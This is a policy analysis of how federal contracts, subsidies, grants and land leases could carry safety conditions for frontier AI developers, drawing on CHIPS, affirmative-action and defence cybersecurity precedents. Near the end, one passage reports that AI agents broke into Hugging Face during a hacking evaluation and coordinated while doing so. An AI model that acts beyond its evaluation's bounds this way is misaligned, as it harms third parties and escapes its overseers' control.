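The Energy Department's national laboratories have supercomputers and scientific data that developers can't easily buy. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific discovery by combining these resources with AI. The following month, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Trump's order calls for strict rules on data access and cybersecurity for outside partners. These are contract-specific conditions that protect the government's information, much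 like GSA's data rules.

The laboratories could ask for more because they employ people who know how nuclear weapons work, and developers can't lawfully recreate that knowledge. Anthropic has already worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. A laboratory could offer such help on condition that the developer share new models before release and report what it fixes. The developer has a reason to agree even without a subsidy, because it would learn things from the tests that it could not safely find out alone.

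The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give researchers and educators computing power, data and models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined as contributors, so losing access would not threaten their own work. But an academic group that needs donated computing to train a biological design model might readily accept a requirement to test the model first. That condition would fill part of the gap that the July 2026 gain-of-function policy leaves for computational research.

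### What chipmakers accepted

Large companies have accepted demanding conditions when the subsidy was big enough. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to encourage U.S. semiconductor manufacturing. Intel, Micron, Samsung and TSMC agreed to awards capped at about $4.7 billion to $7.9 billion each.

In return, the statute barred recipients from substantially expanding advanced chip production in China and other countries of concern for ten years. This condition is entity-wide because it limits factories that the subsidy does not pay for. The government can demand its money back if a company breaks it. The Commerce Department added its own requirements that companies seeking more than $150 million plan childcare for their workers and share some of their profits if a project did much better than forecast.

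The Biden administration argued that a childcare plan would help companies recruit enough workers to run the new factories. Critics thought such terms raised costs and slowed construction. The companies signed anyway, which suggests they valued the money more than the freedom they gave up. Whether the conditions changed what the companies did is less certain, since some of them may have had no plans to expand in China.

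The terms were also easy to renegotiate. In August 2025, the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it the unpaid part of the company's CHIPS award. As part of the deal, the administration dropped the profit-sharing and repayment terms on $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. A later administration could drop a safety condition in the same way if it wanted something else from the company.

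Congress has not set up a comparable grant programme for frontier models. If agencies used Executive Order 14318 to offer large loans or grants for data centres, they could attach conditions, though the law limits how far those conditions can control a recipient's speech outside the funded programme. A developer would then compare the terms with what private lenders offered.

### Broadband money and state AI laws

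The administration has also tried to use broadband funds to influence AI regulation. In 2021, Congress created a $42.45 billion programme to extend high-speed internet, with the money distributed through the states. In 2025, some senators proposed requiring states to suspend their AI laws to receive a share of new broadband funding, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump directed the Commerce Department to withhold certain leftover broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allowed.

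This condition puts pressure on states, not on developers. If a state repealed its safety-testing law to keep its broadband money, developers there would have fewer duties. A future administration could reverse the condition and favour states that require testing, but states would still have to pass and enforce the laws.

### Support that could carry safety conditions

Leases on federal land are the most practical way to attach safety conditions to a frontier developer's own models. An agency could require the company to protect the weights it stores at the site and to let government experts test the models it trains there. Both duties concern what happens on government property, so they should be easier to defend than rules for the whole company. But a developer could train a riskier model on private land. If the agency tried to cover every model the company makes, it would need firmer legal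 authority, and the developer would have more reason to look for another site.

Laboratory partnerships suit testing for nuclear and similar risks, and they cost little to set up. But they depend on goodwill, because a developer that dislikes the results can leave. Grants and public computing are better for placing conditions on universities and small firms, especially those training biological models. They could also pay for evaluators whose methods a regulator or federal customer might later adopt.

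A subsidy on the scale of the CHIPS awards is the only support discussed here that might persuade a frontier developer to accept limits on all its work. Congress would have to authorise the limits and appropriate the money. It would also be subsidising some of the best-funded companies in the world. A law requiring the same tests of every developer would cost the government far less.

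## Did earlier purchasing conditions change how companies behave?

Nobody appears to have measured whether a federal purchasing condition has changed how a frontier AI developer trains or tests its models. The conditions are too new, and the companies hold most of the relevant information. Economists and auditors have closely studied some older conditions on hiring and cybersecurity.

### Hiring by federal contractors

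Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson issued in 1965, required federal contractors to take active steps against employment discrimination. Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2023) put its coverage at about a fifth of the US workforce, while *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) quotes an official estimate of about a quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

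The duties applied to the whole firm, including workplaces that did no federal work. A firm with at least 50 employees and a federal contract of $50,000 or more had to write a plan for each workplace every year. The plan compared the firm's employment of minorities and women with the supply of qualified workers nearby, and set goals for closing any gap. The firm had to make a good-faith effort to carry out the plan.

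A simple comparison of contractors with other firms could mislead, because firms that seek federal work may already hire differently. Miller instead used annual workforce reports from 1978 to 2004 to follow the same workplaces as they gained and lost contractor status. His main sample has 36,030 workplaces, belonging to 8,532 firms, that became contractors and later stopped. He compared them with 161,703 workplaces that never had contractor status, using this model:

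$$\text{share}_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_{rt} + \gamma X_{it} + \sum_j \theta_j D^{j}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The share is the percentage of employees at workplace *i* in year *t* who are black. α removes permanent differences between workplaces, λ removes changes common to a region in a given year, and X adjusts for the size of the workplace. D marks a workplace *j* years after its first contract, where *j* is negative for earlier years, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Each θ estimates how far the share has moved since the year before the contract. If the method works, θ should stay near zero until the contract begins.

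The black share of employees began to rise after the first federal contract, and five years later it was about 0.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. At an average workplace in the sample, which had 170 employees, about 23 of them black, that meant one or two more black employees.

The share kept rising after firms stopped being contractors, by another 0.8 points over five years, though growth slowed from about 0.32 points a year to about 0.17. Miller found that firms that later won another contract behaved no differently from those that didn't, which suggests that firms weren't keeping up their efforts because they expected more contracts. He suggests that firms had already paid for better ways of finding and judging applicants, such as job tests, trained personnel staff and links with schools, and that these remained useful. His evidence is only suggestive, and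 he can't rule out other explanations, such as managers correcting mistaken beliefs about black applicants.

The persistence result is a limited guide to policy. Miller's firms left the programme while it was still running for everyone else, whereas the 2025 revocation ended the whole order. About half the workplaces in his main sample were in retail, and he left out firms that were already contractors when his records of them began. Some of the black workers whom contractors hired might otherwise have worked for another employer, so the gains at contractors don't establish an equal gain across the economy. Miller also found little effect on women's employment.

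*Affirmative Action and the Occupational Advancement of Minorities and Women During 1973-2003* (Kurtulus, 2012) studied more than 100,000 large private firms. It found that the share of minorities and women in well-paid skilled jobs grew more at contractors than at other firms, though mainly in certain periods. *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (Kurtulus, 2015) found that contractors' gains relative to other firms were largest in the 1970s and early 1980s. The Reagan administration cut the enforcement agency's funding in the early 1980s, so the timing is consistent with enforcement having mattered, but much else also changed in those years.

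Kurtulus's estimates for black workers are much smaller than Miller's, at less than 0.1 points. The Richmond Fed attributes the difference to the comparison group. Kurtulus compared current contractors with firms that held no contract at the time, some of which were former contractors. If the order raised the black share of employees by 0.8 points at both a former and a current contractor, comparing the two would show no effect. Miller avoided this problem by comparing contractors with firms that had never held a contract.

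The order had these effects with little direct enforcement. Inspectors reviewed about 1% of covered workplaces in 2004, a busy year. By 2001, the government had debarred only 43 of the more than 500,000 companies that had held contracts since 1972. But firms had to keep detailed records for inspectors, and gains were larger at firms with several workplaces, which inspectors had historically been more likely to review.

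### Defence cybersecurity

Since 2016 the Department of Defense has required contractors to apply 110 security requirements from NIST publication SP 800-171 to systems that hold controlled unclassified information. This is sensitive material, such as engineering drawings, that is not secret enough to classify. At first the department largely took contractors' word that they complied. In 2019 its Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

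Some contractors greatly overstated their compliance. Contractors score themselves from −203 to 110, where 110 means that they meet every requirement. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the real score was −142, but it did not correct its report until June 2023, after receiving a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle the False Claims Act case in 2025. A remark quoted in GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* suggests that government assessors commonly find scores 100 to 150 points below what contractors reported. That is an impression, and neither prosecutors nor assessors choose firms at random, so the average gap is unknown.

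The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check these claims. Many contractors would need certification from an accredited outside assessor to win work. The Biden administration reviewed the programme in 2021, cut its five levels to three and let more firms assess themselves, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). The first phase, which required only self-assessments, began in November 2025. Outside certification was due to follow on 10 November 2026.

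On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the outside assessments. John Tenaglia, who later issued the defence guidance on unbiased AI, made the suspension binding with a class deviation on 3 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. Contracting officers had to remove the certification requirement from solicitations and existing contracts. The 110 security requirements remain in force, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review* (2026), so the suspension changed only how the government verifies compliance.

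A task force then proposed short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in effect at a House subcommittee hearing on 18 November (MeriTalk, *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*), and the department appears not to have lifted it by early December.

Outside assessment also had practical problems. There were only around 100 assessment organisations in May, and experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the department needed thousands. GAO criticised the department for having no documented plan for a shortage. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose. A defence audit also found that two assessors had been authorised without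 signing the required agreements and codes of conduct, according to Mondaq's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said "Compliance doesn't equal security," because an assessment records a company's security on a single day. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in keeping them, told the department that self-assessment had already failed. Both points are reasonable, since a weakness can appear after a company is certified, and past self-reported scores give the department little reason to trust self-assessments that nobody has verified.

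The False Claims Act gives contractors another reason to report honestly. On 3 November, ILC Dover and its affiliate ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over claims for payment made between January 2018 and October 2024, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government alleged that the companies lacked required security plans, submitted inaccurate assessments and stored defence information with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the rules. The government did not identify a cyberattack or data breach, and the settlement doesn't prove the allegations. The threat of liability may deter some false statements, but enforcement is a slow way to find them. This settlement came almost nine years after the first disputed claims.

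It is unclear whether CMMC made contractors more secure, because no one appears to have compared their security before and after with a suitable control group. Redspin surveyed contractors in summer 2026. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 78.2% were still working towards certification or already had it, while 21.9% had delayed or slowed their efforts. Only 23.3% of prime contractors were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Redspin sells assessments, and firms that care about certification may have been more likely to answer. Still, the survey suggests that prime contractors can keep enforcing a condition for a while after the government suspends it.

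### Signed statements about software

OMB tried a lighter form of attestation for software in September 2022, two years after hackers entered several federal agencies' networks through a corrupted update to SolarWinds software. In memorandum M-22-18, it told agencies to use software only if its producer attested to following secure development practices drawn from NIST guidance.

The government released the common attestation form in March 2024. A company's chief executive, or someone with authority to bind the company, had to sign statements that it:

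- built the software in secure environments;
- made a good-faith effort to keep its source-code supply chain trustworthy;
- kept records of where its code and components came from, as far as feasible;
- used automated tools or similar processes to look for vulnerabilities.

A company could sign one attestation for all its products or separate ones for individual products. If it couldn't attest to a practice, it could explain how it was reducing the risk and submit a plan to fix the problem. It could also provide an approved outside assessor's report instead of signing the form. Agencies had to collect attestations for critical software by June 2024 and for other covered software by September 2024.

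No published study appears to show how many companies changed their practices and how many simply attested to what they already did. President Biden wrote in a January 2025 cybersecurity order that some suppliers had committed to secure practices but left well-known vulnerabilities unfixed. He planned to make vendors submit evidence with their attestations and have the government's cybersecurity agency check it. President Trump canceled those plans in June 2025. OMB rescinded memorandum M-22-18 in January 2026, calling its process burdensome and unproven, and left each agency to decide what assurance it needed. Agencies may still use the attestation form.

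The experience shows that the government can easily get companies to sign a promise but learns little from it without checking. OMB was right that the process was unproven, but Trump had cancelled the checks that might have shown whether it worked.

### Whether compliance drives suppliers away

The Small Business Administration estimates that CMMC compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and $388,600 if it can assess itself, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). If the two groups of firms are otherwise similar, removing the outside assessor would save only about a third of the cost, because the rest comes from meeting and documenting the requirements. Actual prices vary, and the head of SmartCert, a company with five employees, told the House subcommittee that it had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment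 and repairs.

These costs matter most to firms that do little defence work. Suppose a machine shop sells $2 million of parts a year to defence contractors and keeps 10% as profit. It would earn $600,000 over the three years that a certificate normally lasts, and compliance at the higher estimate would take almost all of that. A firm with $20 million in annual defence sales and the same profit margin would spend about a tenth of its profit. The machine shop could reasonably decide to sell to other customers instead.

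Small and medium-sized suppliers told Reuters, in *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026), that costs and long waits for audits had made them reconsider defence work. The Pentagon went further, saying compliance was forcing innovative companies out. It relied partly on the Small Business Administration, whose job is to speak for small firms.

It is plausible that CMMC discourages some small suppliers, but the available figures don't show that it caused a large exodus. The Department of Defense relies on about 200,000 companies, according to GAO, but a single total cannot show how many left because of the rules. In a separate 2021 report, GAO found that the number of small businesses receiving defence contracts fell by 43% between fiscal years 2011 and 2020, although the department's spending with small businesses rose. The decline came entirely before the first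 CMMC rule took effect in November 2020. Earlier cybersecurity duties might have contributed to it, but so might larger contracts, mergers and other procurement rules.

Several witnesses at the November hearing said the department labels too much information as sensitive, which forces companies to protect whole sets of files when only a few files need protection. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a manufacturer in Georgia, warned that specialist subcontractors such as heat-treatment shops might drop out. More careful labelling would reduce the burden without lowering the standard for information that needs protection.

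### What might carry over to frontier AI

Any comparison with frontier AI developers is an inference, because the studies cover ordinary employers and defence suppliers.

Verification has the strongest support. The hiring order required records that an inspector could check, whereas defence contractors' unchecked scores were often unreliable. M-26-04 depends mostly on documents that AI developers write about themselves, much as the defence department once depended on self-reported scores. Outside checks could be easier to organise for AI because there are only a few frontier developers, compared with thousands of defence suppliers, but the assessors would need rarer skills. Assessors could check whether a developer limits staff access to its model weights much as they check a defence contractor's systems, but there is less agreement on how to establish that a model is safe to release.

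Conditions probably also work better when the federal government accounts for a large share of a company's sales, but the evidence for this is less direct. Miller did not measure how much of each firm's revenue came from the government. Many of the workplaces he studied were in retail, where the share was presumably small, yet hiring still changed. The share seems to matter mainly relative to the cost of complying, as it does for the machine shop. Frontier developers earn most of their money from other customers, so they would probably accept conditions that cost little to meet and resist expensive ones.

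Companies also seem more likely to keep following a condition after a contract ends when they can cheaply apply it everywhere. A firm that has improved how it recruits has little reason to go back to its old methods. A frontier developer that built a testing team or better security for its weights to win federal work might keep them too. A limit on training would be different, because the developer would give up something valuable as long as it complied and could resume training as soon as the condition ended.

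In September 2026 the defence department proposed moving away from company-wide duties in another area, cost accounting. Its special accounting rules would apply only to the covered contracts and closely related costs, partly to attract commercial companies, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing* (2026). Those rules require companies to keep separate accounts that have little use outside government work, so a safety test that a developer can run once for all its customers should meet less resistance.

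The hiring order was in force for nearly 60 years, long enough for firms to build departments around it. CMMC went through a redesign and a suspension before its main requirement began, and M-22-18 lasted about 40 months. M-26-04 will lapse after two years unless OMB extends it. A developer might comply by writing the required documents, then wait to see whether the policy lasts before paying for anything more expensive. Congress could reduce that uncertainty by putting a condition in a statute, which a new President could not revoke by order.

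## How strong is the incentive to accept federal terms?

A developer can weigh the burden of a federal condition against the value of federal business. That business brings in very little direct revenue. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business ahead of IPO*, Anthropic told investors before its stock-market listing that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue. The company also warned that officials' attitudes towards it could affect its commercial customers and partners, who provide nearly all of its income.

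### Contract money and revenue

Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, and this one is based on about a month of usage and subscription charges. Anthropic calculated it from internal data that no outside party has verified. The $17 billion it reported for the third quarter is probably unaudited too, as quarterly figures usually are.

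OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less certain. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in September. Investors had earlier estimated $70 billion by applying Anthropic's method to OpenAI's sales. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes the third-quarter figure to one unnamed person.

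The 2025 defence agreements had ceilings of $200 million each. Anthropic's and OpenAI's covered two years, so each company could earn at most an average of $100 million a year from its agreement.

| Federal amount | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's defence ceiling, $100 million a year | Run rate of about $9 billion, end of 2025 | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's defence ceiling, $100 million a year | Run rate of about $65 billion, end of July 2026 | 0.15% |
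| Anthropic's defence ceiling, $100 million a year | Run rate of about $81 billion, end of October 2026 | 0.12% |
| OpenAI's defence ceiling, $100 million a year | Annualised revenue of about $50 billion, September 2026 | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's known defence obligations, $5.5 million in total | Annualised revenue of about $50 billion, September 2026 | 0.01% |

*Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*, published by Asianet Newsable, gives the figure for the end of 2025, and Reuters reported the July figure from one unnamed source. Even the full two-year ceiling is about 0.3% of $65 billion. As Anthropic grew, the defence agreement became a much weaker incentive, and by October the department would have had to offer far more money to have the same effect.

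Obligations, the sums the government has legally committed, are smaller still. The contract database HigherGov lists only the initial $2.0 million under OpenAI's agreement, in a record last modified on 31 March 2026. It lists another $3.5 million under a Cyber Command agreement with OpenAI. In the third quarter, OpenAI took in the combined $5.5 million about every 73 minutes. The journalist Jack Poulson points out that other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website, so the true total may be higher. Comparable figures for Anthropic, Google and xAI do not appear to be public.

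Total federal AI spending is growing fast. Brookings found $7.2 billion in obligations on AI contracts in 2026, up from $675 million in 2024, and potential awards of $91.8 billion, most of which agencies may never spend. Many companies share the $7.2 billion, but even if it were all one year's spending and all went to OpenAI and Anthropic, it would equal only about 5.5% of their combined annualised revenue.

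### What developers wanted from $1 deals

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1 per agency, and Google charged $0.47. They made these offers through OneGov, GSA's programme for negotiating government-wide discounts. Models are expensive to run, so the developers almost certainly lost money on the deals and must have expected to gain in some other way.

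The first benefit of the OneGov deals for AI developers was more users. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which gave about 3.4 million people access to AI tools. The official, Birgit Smeltzer, also said that prices would "eventually increase".

*The coming AI reckoning* (Garland, 2026) describes the deals as a "buy-in", a low opening price that pays off once the customer cannot easily leave. It cites Microsoft, whose software contract with the Department of Veterans Affairs is worth $930 million a year. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, made a similar argument in formal protests against the deals. He noted that they generally covered chatbots but left out the programming interfaces that agencies need to build tools that work with several vendors' models. GAO dismissed the protests for lack of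 jurisdiction, without deciding whether he was right. But Microsoft took about 30 years to build its position, and an agency can probably replace a chatbot more easily than its email and office software.

The cheap deals are now ending. OpenAI replaced its offer with half-price usage until the end of 2028 (FedScoop, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*), and Anthropic followed with a 40% discount (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). But Google has extended its $0.47 price until 28 February 2027 (FedScoop, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a minimum purchase, so an agency that dislikes either developer's conduct can use its models less.

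OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, which gives a rough idea of how much revenue federal users might eventually bring in. If the government paid that fee for 3.5 million people, it would spend $630 million a year before usage charges, or about 1.3% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

### Benefits beyond the contract price

A developer with its own FedRAMP authorisation can sell to agencies without relying on a cloud company's. It can probably also use the authorisation to reassure banks and hospitals, which face strict security rules. Access to classified work brings knowledge as well as sales. Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* describes Financial Times reporting that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency to help staff use and customise its models.

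The value of political goodwill is harder to estimate. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, records for both. These are small sums, but officials have powers that can affect a developer's whole business. In June the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers until the department relented. The restrictions may have been unrelated to the defence dispute. Still, Anthropic earned about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so 26 hours without sales would cost it as much revenue as the full ceiling of its defence contract.

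Developers' reliance on cloud companies gives them another reason to stay on good terms with the government. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, and Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider. All three reached defence agreements in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic depends heavily on its suppliers, with about $70.7 billion due under purchase and lease commitments in the year from October 2026, mostly for computing. If officials could make those suppliers choose between Anthropic and the military, Anthropic might lose the computing it needs to run its models. Hegseth demanded roughly that choice in his unlawful February post.

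The value of government goodwill also varies by company. SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors that strong relationships with government agencies are critical to its business. A dispute with the government over a model would therefore put much more than its AI sales at risk.

A government contract can also hurt a developer's other business by putting off some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* warned in 2025 that ties to the Pentagon might alienate some of Claude's users.

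### When a developer accepts

These considerations fit into a simple condition. A developer that cares only about money accepts federal terms if

$$\pi + S + P > C$$

Here π is the profit on the contract and S is the value of the side benefits. P is the expected penalty the developer avoids by accepting, which is the probability of a penalty multiplied by the resulting loss. C is the extra cost of complying, compared with what the developer would have done anyway.

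A hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue faces two federal conditions. The first requires it to keep government data separate and run extra tests on its federal chatbot. The second requires outside tests before it releases any new model to anyone. The outside tests cost $50 million a year, and the delays they cause cost another $500 million in lost sales.

| Invented figures, $ million a year | Federal chatbot only | Every new model |
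|---|---|---|
| Contract profit (π) | 20 | 20 |
| Side benefits (S) | 60 | 60 |
| Penalty avoided (P) | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of complying (C) | 15 | 550 |
| Result | Accepts, and gains 65 | Refuses, because accepting would lose 470 |

Doubling the contract profit would change neither decision. The developer would accept the second condition only if the profit rose from $20 million to more than $490 million.

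The government can close the gap much more cheaply by threatening a penalty. Suppose officials might respond to a refusal by excluding the developer, which would cost it $3 billion in commercial sales. If the developer puts the chance of exclusion at 10%, P is $300 million and it still refuses, but at 20%, P is $600 million and it accepts. The threshold is just under 16%.

A condition changes a developer's behavior only if it requires something the developer wouldn't otherwise do, and the developer gains more by accepting than it loses by complying. Many conditions that are easy to meet require things developers already do, such as publishing a model card. Developers will readily accept these conditions, but their acceptance is poor evidence that the government influenced them.

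Developers also weigh things that are hard to express in dollars. Staff may resign over a contract, or executives may think a use is wrong at any price. Anthropic refused the defence department's terms even though Hegseth had warned it of possible penalties. It may have thought the courts would block the penalties, or it may have valued its two restrictions more than the money. Refusing can also attract customers, and Poulson thinks the dispute became effective marketing for Anthropic. A developer may worry that accepting one demand will invite another.

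### Separate versions for government

Developers can make compliance less burdensome by building a separate version for the government. Anthropic offers Claude Gov for national security work under a usage-policy addendum, which Mondaq's *ICYMI* describes. It also runs a platform called Claude for Government and added Fable 5.1 to it in September (Alder 2026, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*). OpenAI has ChatGPT Gov.

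Suppose an agency wants the hypothetical developer's model to check every factual claim against a source before it answers, and the checking slows the model down. If the developer changed the model for everyone, it would lose $200 million a year in sales to impatient customers. A separate federal version would cost $30 million. Contract profit and side benefits are still worth $80 million, so the developer accepts only if it can make the separate version. If federal staff account for 1% of the model's use, the other 99% does not change.

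The agency gets what it paid for, but an official who hoped to make AI more accurate for the public has achieved very little. GSA's final AI clause, which Legal 500 describes as narrower in scope, makes it easier for a developer to keep its government product separate from its public one.

A separate government version is more attractive when the government wants a developer to loosen its restrictions. Because Claude Gov is separate from the public version, Anthropic can let it fulfill intelligence analysts' requests that the public version would refuse. A single model for everyone would force Anthropic to choose between its federal customers' needs and its safeguards for the public.

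Some conditions are hard to confine to a developer's federal products. If its federal and public products share an underlying model, protecting that model's weights protects both, and testing the model's capabilities provides information about both. These conditions would have wider effects, but the developer would also have more reason to resist them if they were expensive.

### The government's own dependence

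The government also has to worry about losing developers. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) stopped using Claude after Trump's February order and later resumed. In October it announced that it would buy Claude without a competition when the $1 deal ended. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarising and similar functions. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar, told FedScoop that this looked like an admission of dependence (*HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*).

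HHS then said the contract would last six months while it arranged a longer-term replacement. David Timm, a government contracts lawyer, doubted that the department needed Claude so badly, because it had managed "to muddle through" during the ban, presumably with other models (quoted in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*). He is probably right about ordinary office work, since several companies sell products that can summarise a document. Moving thousands of staff to another chatbot is still inconvenient, and HHS seems to have preferred to avoid it.

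An agency depends more on a developer whose model is clearly better than others at an important task. The best example is the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos for cyber operations while its parent department was excluding Anthropic. The developer knows that an agency in that position cannot easily threaten to leave.

Having several vendors strengthens the government's threats. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon just hours after Trump orders* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI reached its defence agreement within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. A developer that refuses a term must therefore expect a rival to take the work. Even if all the developers dislike a term, each has a reason to accept it before the others do, and a formal agreement to refuse together could raise antitrust problems.

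But splitting a budget among several developers also gives each less to gain by accepting the agency's terms. Competition helps the agency only if at least one good supplier is able and willing to agree, which was doubtful for GSA's March ban on foreign components. If only the developer with the weakest model accepts a strict safety condition, the agency must choose between the condition and a better product.

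### Is federal demand too small to matter?

The argument that federal demand hardly matters rests on revenue figures. When the government broke with Anthropic, Fortune (2026) wrote that losing a $200 million contract was not a major loss for a company expecting at least $18 billion in revenue that year. *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, by the technology research firm TBR, likewise describes government work as a small part of OpenAI's revenue despite the company's many federal deals.

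The view that the indirect effects are large also has support from Fortune, whose greater concern was how many other businesses would have to stop using Claude. Anthropic claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. The federal government spends about $140 billion a year on technology, so today's AI contracts may be a poor guide to what a favoured developer could eventually sell.

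Anthropic's stock-market listing is evidence against the most alarming version of this view. On 19 November, eight weeks after the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, the company went public at an offer price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. It raised more than $107 billion, including private placements, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors evidently did not expect the exclusion to ruin the company. However, the California injunction was still protecting most of its other business, so the listing is weak evidence of what a wider penalty would do.

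The revenue figures are convincing evidence that federal contracts are too small to persuade a leading developer to make major changes in how it trains or releases its models. The government can apply much more pressure by threatening a developer's other customers, suppliers or investors, but this relies largely on powers other than purchasing, and courts may block it.

OpenAI may be more exposed to such threats than Anthropic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports third-quarter operating losses of $10.9 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic. A year's share of OpenAI's defence ceiling would cover less than a day of its losses. OpenAI therefore needs investors far more than it needs the defence department's money, and a public fight with the government could make investors harder to find.

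## What stays out of reach when a developer declines federal business?

A developer that declines federal business has no contractual duties to the government. Even a developer that accepts it still controls most decisions about how it trains, stores and uses frontier models, because current contract terms mainly protect the government's data and the product an agency buys.

### Six functions and four kinds of developer

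The table lists six things a regulator of frontier AI might want to do and shows how far federal contract terms already achieve each one. It covers the GSA and Energy Department clauses, OMB's memoranda and the published defence terms. The unpublished defence agreements may contain more.

| Function | Developer that sells directly | Developer that supplies an integrator | Developer with no federal link | Foreign or open-weight developer |
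|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of training runs | None; GSA gets 30 days' notice before a new model enters the product | None; the integrator gives GSA the notice about the product | None | None |
| Testing before release | None before public release; agencies may test what they buy, and Energy requires bias tests | Agencies may test the integrator's product; Energy's clause also binds subcontractors | None | Agencies may test a product built on the model |
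| Protection of model weights | Security rules for the system that serves the agency, but not for the training cluster | The same rules, which the integrator or cloud provider usually has to meet | None | None; anyone can already copy published weights |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours under GSA's clause, if the incident affects the contract's model and may affect government data | The integrator reports; the developer shares the duty only if it handles government data | None | The company that runs the model for the agency reports |
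| Limits on internal use | None | None | None | None |
| Power to halt development | None; agencies can only stop their own use | None; agencies can only stop using the product | None | None; the Department of Defense may not use certain foreign models |

Even a direct vendor has few duties before it puts a model on sale. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for eight months, to write code and run experiments, before offering it to anyone. No standard contract term requires the developer to tell an agency that the model exists. If someone steals the weights in the third month, GSA's 72-hour deadline doesn't apply, because no agency uses the model.

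The FY2026 defence authorisation act prohibits the Department of Defense from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its parent High-Flyer, or "covered nations", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A pending House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies buying software that relies on them. These bans may protect the government's systems, but they give DeepSeek no reason to test its models more carefully, because better testing would not lift a ban based on where the company is from.

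### Why stricter terms would not close the gap

A developer accepts federal terms only while the benefits exceed the burden of complying, so agencies can't keep adding duties without losing suppliers. The developer can decline to bid, let a contract expire, or sell only through a cloud provider that takes on most of the duties. By contrast, a company that dislikes a law must comply or leave the market.

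Harm can also occur before any sale. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. OpenAI later described how the agents had coordinated (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). OpenAI was already a defence contractor, but the agents were not doing government work. GSA's clause, which took effect in October, would probably not have required a report of such an incident unless it also affected a model an agency was using.

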